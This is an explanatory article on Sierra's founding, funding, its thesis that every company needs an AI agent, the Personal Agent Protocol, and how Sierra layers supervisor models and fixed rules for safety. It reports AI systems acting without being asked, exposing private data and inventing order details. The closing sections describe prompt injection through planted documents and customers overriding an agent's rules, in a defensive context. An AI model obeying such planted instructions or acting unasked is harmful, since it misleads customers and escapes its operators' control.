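# Sierra: how Clay Bavor and Bret Taylor founded it, and their case that every company will need an AI agent

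## How was Sierra founded, launched and funded?

Sierra is a San Francisco company that builds AI agents for other businesses. The agents talk with each business's customers by phone and message, under the business's own name, and act on requests such as returns or subscription changes. Clay Bavor, who had spent his whole career at Google, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, started Sierra in 2023 and launched it publicly on 13 February 2024. They believe that every company will need such an agent. Investors had put about $1.6 billion into Sierra by the middle of 2026, and in November the founders announced that they were raising $1.75 billion more, at a valuation of $30 billion.

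A large language model is an AI system that has learned to interpret and produce language from a very large amount of text. It can give different answers to the same question. An AI agent is software built on such models that also takes actions through other computer systems. A language model on its own can only guess where a customer's parcel is, because its training text did not include the order. An agent can look up the order in the retailer's records and, if the retailer allows it, change the delivery address.

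Older customer service chatbots had neither ability. Programmers wrote replies to the questions they expected, and if a customer phrased a request differently, the chatbot apologised instead of answering. About 15 months after leaving Google, Bavor described these systems in *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*, a podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, one of Sierra's investors. He called them "a pile of hard-coded rules" that grew brittle over the years. His favourite example was the chat window that offers four buttons and disables the text box. One advantage of rules is that the chatbot can only send replies that somebody wrote. An agent composes its own replies, so it can make mistakes that nobody anticipated.

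### The founders before Sierra

Bavor and Taylor met at Google in the mid-2000s, where both began in the company's training programme for young product managers. Taylor helped create Google Maps and left in 2007. He co-founded FriendFeed, a social network, and became Facebook's chief technology officer after Facebook bought it. He then started Quip, which made writing and planning software for offices. Salesforce, one of the biggest suppliers of business software, bought Quip for $750 million in 2016. Taylor became co-chief executive of Salesforce alongside its founder, Marc Benioff, before leaving. Sierra competes with Salesforce for the same sort of buyer.

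Bavor stayed at Google for 18 years. He worked on search and advertising, then ran product and design for the office tools Google now calls Workspace, including Gmail and Google Docs. He spent his last decade there on longer-term projects. He took charge of virtual reality in 2015, worked on Google Lens, which identifies what a phone's camera sees, and led Google Labs, whose staff were already building early applications on language models.

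That job gave him a view of the technology that few outsiders had. Bavor tried a prototype of the chatbot Meena before Google's researchers described it in 2020, and he told Sequoia Capital that he had an uncanny sense of someone on the other side. In mid-2022 he and colleagues were testing PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They asked it to explain the 2008 financial crisis through films. PaLM compared the crisis to *Inception*, with debt inside debt instead of dreams inside dreams. Bavor also recalled the first pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, of chairs shaped like avocados, which no one had drawn before.

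A few well-remembered replies are weak evidence of what a model can do reliably, and reliability is most of what a business wants from customer service. But they do explain Bavor's timing. He already had a hunch when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By his account, ChatGPT let people see the potential of these models without writing code.

### From a lunch to a launch

The company came out of a single conversation, although the accounts of it differ by about a month. Bavor places it in December 2022. Kylie Robison, a reporter at the business magazine Fortune, places it in January 2023, just after Taylor resigned from Salesforce. As Robison (2024), in *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million*, tells it, Bavor invited his old friend to a Mediterranean restaurant in Palo Alto, and Taylor assumed that he was checking in on him. They drank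 herbal tea for several hours and left having decided to start a company. (They had kept in touch through a monthly poker game, which by Taylor's count takes place about twice a year and by Bavor's about once.)

Either date fits the events that followed. On 9 February 2023 Fortune (2023) reported Taylor's announcement that he and a partner would start an AI company to work on important problems facing business. They had no more specific plan at that point. Bavor left Google in March, and he and Taylor settled on customer service after talking with company executives about what they needed.

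Taylor told Robison that they saw an opening because most companies lack the staff to put new AI to use quickly. Technology companies can do it, he said, because they have "buildings full of engineers" who follow the research. Sierra would therefore build working agents for its clients, while rivals sold tools and left clients to build their own. Bavor compared this to buying furniture. A person could buy lumber, cushions and fabric and make a couch, but "most people just want to buy a couch." Robison pointed out that a company doing the work for each client may grow more slowly than one that only sells software.

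When it launched in February 2024, Sierra had about 30 staff and an office in San Francisco's SoMa district. By the company's count, its agents were handling hundreds of thousands of conversations a month for four named customers: WeightWatchers, SiriusXM, Sonos and OluKai. The founders had named the company after the mountain range to avoid the robots and metal that people associate with AI. Its competitors included Salesforce, Zendesk and Twilio, which all had customer service products that used AI. Robison judged that the benefits of conversational AI for business were still largely unproven.

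Sierra launched in early 2024, and some reports mistakenly give 2024 as its founding year. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026), for example, dates the founding to "early 2024". But Robison was already calling Sierra a year-old start-up on launch day, and Taylor had announced the venture a year before that.

The choice of starting point matters because Sierra's best-known claims are about speed. Sierra's *Year two in review* reports that the company reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription or contract revenue expressed as a yearly rate, in seven quarters. Taylor announced the figure in November 2025, seven quarters after the February 2024 launch, so the count begins at the launch. Reaching it took closer to eleven quarters if counted from Bavor's departure from Google. That is still very fast,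 but the shorter count leaves out a year in which Sierra was building its product and already had customers using it.

### Taylor's other job

In November 2023, while Sierra was still working in private, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. The deal that settled the dispute made Taylor chair of the board. Taylor, Sierra's chief executive, now also chairs the board of a company that supplies Sierra with models and, like Sierra, sells AI. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had left the same board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of this kind of conflict.

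In *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*, Robison (2024) reports that Taylor told Fortune he saw no inherent problem with having roles at both OpenAI and Sierra. He said his work at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations. OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most tasks as well as people or better, while Sierra made a product for enterprises. He would recuse himself from decisions where the two might overlap.

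Recusal keeps a chair from voting on a conflicted decision, but it does less to limit what the chair knows, since the other decisions still reveal a good deal about the company's plans. It also depends on someone recognising an overlap when it comes up, and the line Taylor drew in 2024 has become less clear. In October 2026 Sierra and Meta announced an open standard for how personal agents, which act for consumers, should deal with businesses. Meta has its own personal agent and competes with OpenAI for the same consumers, so the standard affects OpenAI's interests fairly directly.

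Taylor has kept both positions. On 23 November 2026, *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) described him as OpenAI's chair, and Sierra's website lists his seat on the board.

### The funding rounds

Sierra has raised money at a rising price about once every six to eleven months since its launch.

| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
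| By February 2024 | $110 million in all | Sequoia Capital, Benchmark | about $1 billion (reported) |
| October 2024 | $175 million | Greenoaks | $4.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $350 million | Greenoaks | $10 billion |
| May 2026 | $950 million | GV, Tiger Global | $15.8 billion |
| Announced 23 November 2026 | $1.75 billion | Greenoaks, Lightspeed | $30 billion |

The first valuation is the least certain. Sierra would not comment on it at the launch, and Robison relied on a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking a valuation of almost $1 billion. Later in 2024, Clark and Palazzolo reported in *Bret Taylor's AI Agent Startup Nears Deal* that Greenoaks was about to lead a round at more than three times the earlier valuation, which they gave as $1 billion.

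SiliconANGLE puts Sierra's May 2026 valuation at $15 billion, while Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, puts it at $15.8 billion "post-money", which includes the $950 million just raised. Without that money, the valuation is about $14.9 billion, so the two reports are consistent.

The November round had not closed when the founders announced it. "We're raising $1.75 billion," Taylor and Bavor wrote in Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), without giving a closing date. Stanciuc also reported that day that Sierra was still raising the money. The founders did not specify whether the $30 billion includes the new cash. The four earlier rows add up to $1.585 billion, so completing the November round would bring the total to about $3.3 billion.

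Sierra's $30 billion valuation is the price investors agreed to pay per share for a small block of new shares, multiplied by the total number of shares. If the $30 billion includes the new money, the November investors are buying just under 6 percent of the company. The price therefore depends on what the most willing buyers will pay, and several of them already own shares and gain on paper when it rises. For comparison, Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy all of Fin, another maker of AI for customer support, for $3.6 billion, about an eighth of Sierra's valuation.

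### What the price assumes

Sierra's annual recurring revenue (ARR) has grown quickly. In November 2025 Taylor told the newsletter Sources that it had reached $100 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier (*Sierra's revenue flex*). It was above $150 million when the company began its third year in early 2026. On 30 October 2026 Sierra announced that ARR had passed $400 million, with over $150 million of that added in the third quarter. These figures come from the company. The research firm Sacra, in *Sierra*, estimates that ARR was $26 million at the end of 2024 and $200 million in May 2026.

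Dividing each valuation by the nearest ARR figure shows how much investors paid for each dollar of yearly revenue.

| Round | Valuation | Nearest ARR figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $4.5 billion | $26 million, end of 2024 (Sacra) | 173 |
| September 2025 | $10 billion | $100 million, November 2025 (Taylor) | 100 |
| May 2026 | $15.8 billion | $200 million, May 2026 (Sacra) | 79 |
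| November 2026 | $30 billion | $400 million, October 2026 (Sierra) | 75 |

Sierra's valuation has risen more than sixfold since October 2024, but its multiple of annual recurring revenue (ARR) has fallen by more than half because revenue has grown faster. The multiple is still high. The May figure depends on which ARR is used. Press reports of that round still used $150 million, which would make the multiple 105.

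Sierra would have to grow quickly to justify a price of 75 times ARR. Suppose growth eventually slows and buyers then pay ten times ARR, an illustrative assumption that is fairly generous for a mature software company. To be worth $30 billion, Sierra would need ARR of $3 billion, 7.5 times what it has now. That would take growth of about 50 percent a year for five years, or about 96 percent a year for three. Even then, the November investors would only have their money back. For them to double it in five years, ARR would have to reach $6 billion, which would take growth of about 72 percent a year.

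Those rates look modest next to Sierra's recent growth, since ARR roughly quadrupled in the year to October 2026. But a good part of that growth came late in the period. If Sierra added $150 million in the third quarter and finished at a little over $400 million, it started the quarter at around $250 million. Sacra estimates that it was at $200 million in May, so the pace of growth seems to have about tripled within a few months. If Sierra kept adding $150 million every quarter, it would pass $3 billion in a little over four years. However, one quarter is limited evidence, and a few very large contracts could account for a jump of that size.

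ARR is also a less reliable guide to future revenue for Sierra than for a company that sells fixed subscriptions, because Sierra charges by outcome, for instance for each problem an agent solves. Unless a contract sets a minimum, next year's revenue depends on how many problems the agents solve.

### The bubble and the margins

Taylor has said that AI is in a bubble. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman's belief*, reported his view that the boom would produce losers as well as big winners. Taylor saw the dot-com bubble as a second-year computer science student at Stanford in 1999, and a Bloomberg headline summarizes his attitude to another: *OpenAI Chairman Says a Dot-Com-Like Bust Wouldn't Be All Bad* (2025). This view is convenient for someone who expects to be among the winners, but that does not make it wrong. The crash that began in 2000 ruined many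 internet companies, but some of the survivors became enormous.

A year later, when he and Bavor announced the $30 billion valuation, they were firmer. They acknowledged the worry that the money going into AI will not earn an adequate return, but wrote that "our experience tells a different story." They said some of the oldest and most regulated companies in the world were deploying AI the fastest, and listed 16 customers with roots in the nineteenth century or earlier, from the bank BNY (1784) to Cox Automotive (1898).

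The list is good evidence of demand, because banks and insurers are cautious buyers and would be unlikely to put an experimental product in front of their customers. It is weaker evidence about the bubble, because that worry is about price, and plenty of companies in 1999 had real customers and badly overpriced shares. The founders also offered no comparison with other companies to support the word "fastest".

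ARR does not measure profit. When Sierra launched, a typical agent used four or five AI models for each message it received, and Sierra has to pay for that computing. Under outcome-based pricing, a failed conversation may bring in nothing, though it costs as much to run as a successful one. The founders promise clients that they need not worry about their "token spend", the fees that model suppliers charge by the amount of text processed. Clients like this arrangement, but it puts pressure on Sierra's margins because Sierra carries the risk for them. If models get cheaper, Sierra keeps the difference, but if agents take on longer and harder tasks, costs per conversation could rise.

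Labour is the other large cost for a company that builds its product client by client, as Robison noted in 2024. The founders' answer is Ghostwriter, a Sierra tool that builds, tests and improves agents once a client has set the goals and limits. If it works as they describe, each new client should need less of Sierra's staff time. Taylor and Bavor published no cost or profit figures with the November announcement, so readers can't tell from it how much of each dollar of revenue Sierra keeps.

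## Why do the founders think every company will need its own AI agent?

Taylor and Bavor base their prediction on the history of computing. The web gave companies websites, social networks gave them profile pages, and smartphones gave them apps. Bavor told Sequoia Capital that these changes came in the 1990s, between about 2005 and 2008, and around 2015. Language models are the next change, in the founders' view, because people can now talk to software in ordinary language. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

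1. Each big change in how people use computers has given companies a new way to meet their customers.
2. Language models are such a change, and the new way is conversation.
3. Conversation spares customers from learning how a company arranges its products and procedures.
4. An agent can only hold that conversation well if it has the company's records, policies and tone of voice.
5. So every company will need an agent of its own.

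Bavor's examples concern the third step. A runner on a retailer's website has to guess how a designer arranged the catalogue, clicking from men's to shoes to running shoes to racing shoes. With an agent, the runner could ask for something very light, "kind of like those ones I got last time." His harder example is adding a person to an insurance policy in the insurer's app, where most customers have no idea which menu to open. One client's head of customer experience told him she didn't want customers to need "a master's degree in our product catalog and our corporate processes."

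The insurance example is the better of the two. People add someone to a policy every few years at most, so they never learn the menus, but they can say what they want in one sentence. People like to look at shoes, though, and a page of photographs lets them compare twenty pairs in a few seconds. Conversation also adds little to daily tasks such as checking a bank balance, which takes one tap in a familiar app.

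The fourth step explains why an agent needs the company's data, but not why the agent has to belong to the company. A retailer could instead give an outside assistant access to its records. This gap in the argument matters much more now than it did in 2024, when few assistants could do much with a retailer's records.

### How much are they claiming?

The founders have made three versions of the claim, of varying strength. The weakest is that every company will need an agent. Sierra's launch post in February 2024 used the heading "Every company needs an agent", and Fortune (2024) quotes Taylor making the same prediction at a dinner the next month. A company could fit that description with a modest agent that few customers ever use.

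Taylor had already gone further in February 2024, when he told Steven Levy of Wired that a company's agent would be "just as important as their website." He and Bavor made the strongest version of the claim on 23 November 2026, when they wrote that they had founded Sierra believing that agents would become "the digital front door for every company". In that version, customers normally reach a company through its agent. The founders did not use the phrase in their launch post, but they did predict there that conversational AI would affect customer experience as much as the internet had.

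The founders don't predict in any of these statements that apps or websites will disappear, and headlines about the end of both go well beyond what they said. The founders came closest in the launch post, where they wrote that the best customer experience "is not installing an app or clicking a link" but having a conversation.

### Does the history support them?

The founders make a weaker claim for each successive wave of technology. Taylor said at the Fortune dinner that "every company has a website" but that "most companies had a profile page", and the launch post says apps became the primary customer experience for "many companies". Of the three, only the website comes close to a precedent for every company having an agent. Websites spread so widely because they are cheap to run and customers can reach them without installing anything. Customers can reach an agent just as easily, but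 each conversation costs money.

The list also includes only technologies that succeeded. Virtual reality, which Bavor ran at Google, and smart speakers were new ways of using computers too, but very few companies have needed a virtual showroom. Talking to AI has clearly caught on, unlike virtual reality. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and by November 2025 Sierra put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. But those people chose to talk to ChatGPT, which doesn't mean they want to talk to their insurer's AI agent.

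Companies usually keep their old channels when they add new ones. Websites survived apps and kept growing. The founders observed in 2024 that a site which was a "digital business card" in 1995 now probably handles everything from sales to support. AI can also help create new websites. MediaPost's *Shopify Launches Site-Building Tool, Integrates Meta AI Agent* (2026) describes a new tool from Shopify, whose software runs online stores, that lets a merchant set up a store by talking to an AI.

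The claim that every company will need an AI agent is most plausible for companies with many customers and with products or rules complicated enough that people have to ask for help. Taken literally, it is too broad, because a quarry that sells stone to five builders can handle their questions by phone.

### Why start with customer service?

Customer service fits that description best. Companies already pay people to hold these conversations, so they have a budget that could go to an agent. Bavor says about 80 percent of the conversations happen by phone. Call centres often have flow charts on the wall showing how to handle each request, which give an agent a procedure to follow. It is also fairly easy to check whether the customer's problem was solved, which matters to Sierra because it charges by outcome.

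The founders always meant to go beyond customer service. They listed retail, recommendations and subscription management in the launch post, and in November 2025 Sierra described a single agent that would handle everything from product discovery to loyalty and retention. A year later, the outcomes it charged for included "a loan originated" and "a subscriber saved". Sacra reports that Sierra also launched Horizon, a product whose agents contact customers first, in July 2026. This expansion makes commercial sense because sales bring in money, while service is a cost that clients want to cut. An agent that has just fixed someone's radio also has their attention and information about what they own.

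But sales and retention change whom the agent serves. When an agent fixes a radio, the customer and the company both benefit. When a customer calls to cancel a subscription but ends up keeping it, Sierra's client gets the outcome it pays for, whether or not the customer is better off.

### Why buy an agent, and why from Sierra?

In his comparison with buying a couch, Bavor assumes that an agent has many parts and that most companies lack the skills to assemble them. An agent needs connections to order and customer records, protection for personal data, and thorough testing. Someone also has to choose among models that change every few months. Sierra's client list supports him, since JPMorganChase and Wells Fargo work with Sierra even though they employ thousands of programmers and could build agents themselves.

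Building software is getting cheaper, however. In their November post, the founders marvelled that in 12 months Silicon Valley had gone from writing code by hand to having AI write it. A client's own engineers can use the same AI. Ghostwriter saves Sierra labour, but it also brings the company closer to selling tools, the business Taylor and Bavor set out to avoid in 2024. Albergotti (2024), in *The company using AI to change customer service*, thought execution might matter as much as technology in this market. If so, Sierra's experience with hundreds of clients is worth more than its software.

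Even if every company needs an agent, it doesn't have to buy one from Sierra. Salesforce already stores many companies' customer records, which an agent has to consult, and it can add an agent to a client's existing contract. Its 2026 agreement to buy Fin suggests that it accepts most of the founders' argument and disputes only who should profit from it. Taylor's answer, in Sequoia Capital's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models ft. Bret Taylor of Sierra*, is that incumbents find it harder than start-ups to move from subscriptions to charging for outcomes. A supplier that charges for each employee who uses its software loses income whenever an agent does an employee's work. That is a real handicap, but Salesforce is large enough to absorb it for some time.

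The companies that make the models are a different kind of competitor, because Sierra depends on them for its most important component. Meta has moved furthest into Sierra's market. In June it launched an agent that helps businesses with day-to-day operations (Reuters, *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent*, 2026), and in September it announced an enterprise platform, with an executive, CJ Desai, hired to run it (Meta, 2026). Meta also owns WhatsApp and Instagram, where many people already message businesses. Sierra has some protection because it combines several models and can replace one supplier with another. It has less protection against the agents that model makers are giving to consumers.

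### What if customers send agents of their own?

Meta announced a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), people use it through something like a text thread, and Meta designed it to take more initiative and work for longer than an ordinary chatbot. Three weeks later, Kitson's *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (2026) reported that Muse would soon place orders at Shopify stores by itself.

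This is a problem for Bavor's shoe example. The runner can ask Muse for very light shoes like the last pair, and Muse can search every shop, while a retailer's agent has reason to recommend only the retailer's own stock. The founders would still be right that shoppers prefer conversation, but shoppers would be talking to Meta's agent instead of the retailer's. The retailer would receive the order from software, so a carefully designed brand voice would make no difference.

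Neely (2026), who advises companies on technology in Sydney, warns in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that if agents compare offers in seconds, brand, loyalty and upselling matter less, and the business may become "a fulfilment endpoint" while the agent owns the customer relationship. Part of this is already in place, since Shopify (2026) announced a standard in January, developed with Google, that lets merchants sell directly inside Google's AI search and its Gemini app.

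The insurance example is more convincing. Only the insurer can add a person to its policy, so Muse has to deal with the insurer. It might send the details straight to the insurer's computers, but an unusual case would still need questions and answers. Personal agents therefore threaten a company agent's role in service less than its role in sales, where Sierra hopes to grow.

For now, many companies are blocking personal agents. According to Neely's summary of reporting by The Verge, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (2026), JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block them from customer accounts on security grounds, Delta stops them from booking tickets, and Yelp admits only those that pay. Amazon had already blocked Muse. JPMorgan is also a Sierra client, so at least one very large bank wants its own agent but not its customers' agents. Meta replies that a company which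 turns away an agent turns away the customer behind it. A bank can ignore that for longer than a shoe shop can if its customers rarely switch banks.

The banks' caution looks reasonable. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes Muse acting without being asked, and Meta employees worrying that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. Merchants have also kept some control over sales. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent standards, notes that OpenAI built a checkout into ChatGPT but narrowed the project to product discovery in March 2026, which left merchants more room to run their own checkouts. Neither fact should reassure Sierra for long, because software faults get fixed, and a company that still handles payments may already have customers who no longer talk to it directly.

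### How the Personal Agent Protocol works

Sierra's response was to help write the rules. The open standard that it announced with Meta on 6 October 2026 is called the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy for short. Until then a personal agent usually had two possibilities. Either the company blocked it, or it signed in with the customer's password and could do anything the customer could. The protocol creates some options in between, and a visit goes like this:

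1. **Discovery.** The company publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The personal agent reads it to learn what the company offers and how to connect.
2. **Guest session.** The agent can check stock or ask about a returns policy without identifying the customer.
3. **Sign-in.** If the task involves an account, the customer signs in on the company's own page, so the agent never needs the password. This step uses OAuth, an established standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. A company may also let the agent sign in with the customer's details.
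4. **Permission.** The customer decides whether the agent may only read the account or also change things. Version 1.0 allows finer distinctions, such as separate permissions for orders and saved addresses.
5. **Route.** The company decides whether the agent works through its web pages, through its APIs (connections built for software), or by talking with the company's own agent.

The whole visit is a single session, so the company can connect a question asked as a guest with an order changed later. The Personal Agent Protocol website illustrates this with a fictional customer whose jacket isn't warm enough. The customer's agent, Atlas, reads the shop's file, finds the shop's agent, and asks about returning the jacket and finding something warmer. The customer signs in only when the shop needs to see the order. Sierra would like such visits to give the shop's agent a chance to make a sale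 as well as handle a return, as this one does.

Sierra published a draft of the Personal Agent Protocol on 9 October and version 1.0 on 13 November. Park (2026) describes the release carefully in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a post on a Korean developers' forum. According to Sierra, every Shopify store now publishes the file automatically, Muse looks for the file first on every site it visits, and more than 100 companies have joined as design partners. Customers of Mercury, a financial technology company, can have their agents check balances and request transfers. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings but is still working on letting customers complete purchases within the conversation. Sierra also named the lender Synchrony as a live user, but described it as only exploring what to offer.

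Park then checked some of the live files and found that on 17 November, Mercury and three Shopify stores were still publishing version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used them. Notifications, signed approvals and payments tied to an approval are still to come. The protocol has spread fast for something six weeks old, but most of that reach comes from Shopify and Meta switching it on for everyone.

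### Backers, absentees and rivals

The partners named at the announcement included Shopify, Stripe, Walmart, the mortgage company Rocket and Genesys, which sells call-centre software. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker at poppy.md, lists OpenAI, Visa, Mastercard and Zendesk among the 35 that joined three days later. OpenAI matters most, because without ChatGPT the standard would have covered only part of the consumer market. As of 11 October, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were not among the announced partners.

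Several other standards address related problems, and some companies are backing more than one. Dina (2026) points out in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify had already joined Visa's standard. The comparison below draws on poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) and its companion pages.

| Standard | Main backers | What it covers |
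|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol | Sierra, Meta | What a customer's agent may do at a company |
| Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol | Decagon, Instinct | An agent's identity and its authority from the customer |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, Cloudflare | Proof of an agent's identity with each request |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, Shopify | Shopping, from search to after-sales service |
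| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI, Stripe | Checkout and payment inside an assistant |

Decagon, which competes with Sierra in customer service agents, launched a standard for the same problem on the same day as Sierra. The tracker's editors expect some of these standards to merge or fade. Neely doubts that the winner will earn much from the standard itself. He expects the money to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the sessions. He also notes that the announcement left open who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

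### Does the protocol rescue the thesis?

The mildest version of the founders' claim holds up, with some rewording, if millions of people use personal agents. Companies will then need an official way to deal with those agents, with permissions and a record of what each one did. A company agent is a sensible part of that for anything complicated, such as a disputed refund or a return that might become an exchange.

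But the company agent is "optional", according to the protocol's website. A company can take part with only a website or an API, and one of the site's three worked examples, about a customer whose internet keeps dropping, involves the company's website and a human employee but no company agent. Sierra has helped design a system in which a company can serve personal agents without having its own, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every company needs one.

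Personal AI agents most weaken the claim that a company's agent will be its "front door". Sierra itself wrote in November 2025 that AI assistants such as ChatGPT "are the front door to the Internet", and that everyone would soon have a personal agent. If that is right, many customers will start with Muse or ChatGPT and reach the company's agent later, if at all. The company's agent could still be busy and valuable, as a good service desk is.

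Sacra sees the protocol as an extension of Sierra's business, from running a client's agent to controlling which outside agents may come in and what they may do. That would give Sierra a role even if people stopped talking to company agents, but it would need a different way to charge. Sierra can bill for a refund its agent settles, whether a person or Muse made the request, but not for a change Muse makes to an order directly through the retailer's API, because Sierra's agent isn't involved.

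## How does Sierra try to make an agent safe to put in front of customers?

An agent that can change orders can make mistakes when it does, whether the request comes from a person or from Muse. The founders acknowledged this risk in their launch post for Sierra, where they wrote that language models can misguide customers and can hallucinate, or present false or made-up information as fact. Bavor gave Sequoia Capital two examples, one from Air Canada and one from Sierra's own early work.

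### Two failures

In Bavor's account, Air Canada had a chatbot based on a language model "and apparently not much else". The chatbot made up a policy on fares for bereaved travellers that was more generous than the real one. A customer claimed the refund, Air Canada refused, and the case went to court over about 500 Canadian dollars.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives a somewhat different account. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and isn't a court. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out applications after travel. The reduced fare existed, but the chatbot gave the wrong rule for claiming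 it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

It is also uncertain whether a language model was to blame. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may have written the bad reply.

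The case is better evidence about who is responsible for what a chatbot tells customers. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. A small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent bought from Sierra.

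Bavor's other example, which definitely involved a language model, was an early prototype that Sierra's staff had given five steps for handling a return. When someone asked to return an order, the prototype jumped to step five and tried to return shoes for "johndoe@example.com", order number 123-4567. It had invented both the email address and the order number. An order system would probably reject that request because no such order exists. It would be harder to catch an agent that chose the wrong one of a customer's real orders.

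### How does a return go through the system?

Suppose a customer writes that shoes bought 38 days ago don't fit and asks to send them back. The founders described the main steps to Albergotti and Sequoia Capital in 2024. For this request they would go roughly as follows:

1. **Planning.** A model that specialises in planning works out what to do: identify the customer, find the order, check the policy and offer a refund or exchange.
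2. **Looking things up.** The agent searches the company's documents for the return policy and its records for the order.
3. **Drafting.** A model writes a reply from that material in the company's tone.
4. **Checking.** A supervisor, which is another model, reviews the draft before the customer sees it. If it finds a mistake, it sends the draft back with a correction.
5. **Acting.** The agent asks the order system to record the return. Fixed if-then rules control what it can reach and change, so access and security don't depend on a language model.

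The 38 days could cause trouble at the second step. Bavor found that a shop may have a written limit of 30 days for returns but accept them up to 45 days from repeat customers. Often only four or five long-serving employees know about these exceptions, so Sierra has to interview them. The agent must then apply the exception without revealing it to customers who ask. If the supervisor had only the written policy, it would reject the correct answer.

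Supervisors look for problems such as false statements, medical or financial advice, and attempts by customers to make the agent break its rules. According to Sierra's *Enterprise grade agents*, a supervisor can intercept a reply on a high-risk topic, pass the conversation to a person or end it. It can also take milder action, such as steering the agent away from a competitor's product.

The if-then rules are the most dependable part of the design because they give the same result every time. If they require a customer to sign in before seeing an order, no message to the model will get around that. But the model still chooses which action to request and fills in the details. The rules can block a return on someone else's order, but they won't prevent a return of the sandals when the customer meant the boots. They also wouldn't have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot gave bad information without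 taking any action.

Sierra's *Defense in depth in the age of agents* acknowledges the weaknesses of each layer. Someone can plant instructions in a document that the agent looks up. A persistent customer's messages can sometimes override the company's rules, because the model reads both in the same prompt. Fixed checks only catch what somebody thought to define. Sierra combines the layers so that one can catch what another misses, which works as long as they don't all fail on the same request.

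### Does a second model turn 90 percent into 99?

To show how layers help, Taylor told Albergotti that if one model is right 90 percent of the time and another can detect its errors with the same accuracy, together they are right 99 percent of the time. He was describing a general technique, not measured results from Sierra's agents.

With 100 replies, the calculation looks like this:

| | Checker approves | Checker flags |
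|---|---|---|
| 90 correct replies | 81 | 9 |
| 10 wrong replies | 1 | 9 |

The 99 percent figure comes from the one wrong reply the checker misses. But the checker also flags nine good replies, so half of its 18 warnings are false alarms. For 99 of the 100 final replies to be right, the system must correct all nine errors it flagged and leave the nine good replies intact. If the first model rewrites all 18 and is again right 90 percent of the time, about 97 are right. If the system passes all 18 to employees instead, 81 of the 82 automated replies are right, or 98.8 percent, but employees handle nine conversations unnecessarily.

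All of these results are much better than 90 percent. The bigger risk is that both models make the same mistake. If a retailer forgets to update its return policy, the first model will repeat the old rule, and the checker will find that the reply matches the document. Sierra writes that supervisors "share some of the limitations they're built to detect". If the checker catches only five of the ten errors, accuracy is 95 percent at best.

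Bavor is more optimistic because he has found that language models are better at spotting errors in their own work than at avoiding them. He compares this to proofreading an email. The comparison fits careless slips, but proofreading doesn't help much when the writer has misunderstood the facts.

Accuracy can also be misleading, because a checker that approved every reply would be right on 90 of these 100 but catch none of the errors. A company choosing an agent should ask what share of errors the supervisor catches and how many good replies it blocks.

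Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If each reply has a 99 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, ten replies will all be right about 90 percent of the time. If each reply has a 90 percent chance, all ten will be right about 35 percent of the time. The second model is therefore worth having, although Taylor acknowledged that it makes the system slower and more expensive.

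### Testing, review and personal data

Because a language model's answers vary, a single successful test proves little. Sierra builds up hundreds or thousands of conversation snippets for each client and replays them to check that changes haven't made the agent worse. Before release, the client's own experts try to break the agent.

After release, the client's staff review a sample of conversations, which Sierra weights towards those likely to contain problems. They might correct the agent's reading of a warranty or tell it to use fewer exclamation marks. Each correction becomes another test. Sierra's *Agent Studio* now also lets staff trace every decision the agent made and every tool it used.

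This process is good at preventing known mistakes from coming back, but it is less reliable for mistakes that nobody notices. Moffatt had no reason to complain during the chat and only learned later, from Air Canada's employees, that the chatbot was wrong. A reviewer would have had to know the refund policy to notice the mistake.

Bavor said that Sierra also detects personal details, such as addresses and phone numbers, and masks or encrypts them before putting conversations into long-term storage. This limits the damage from a leak.

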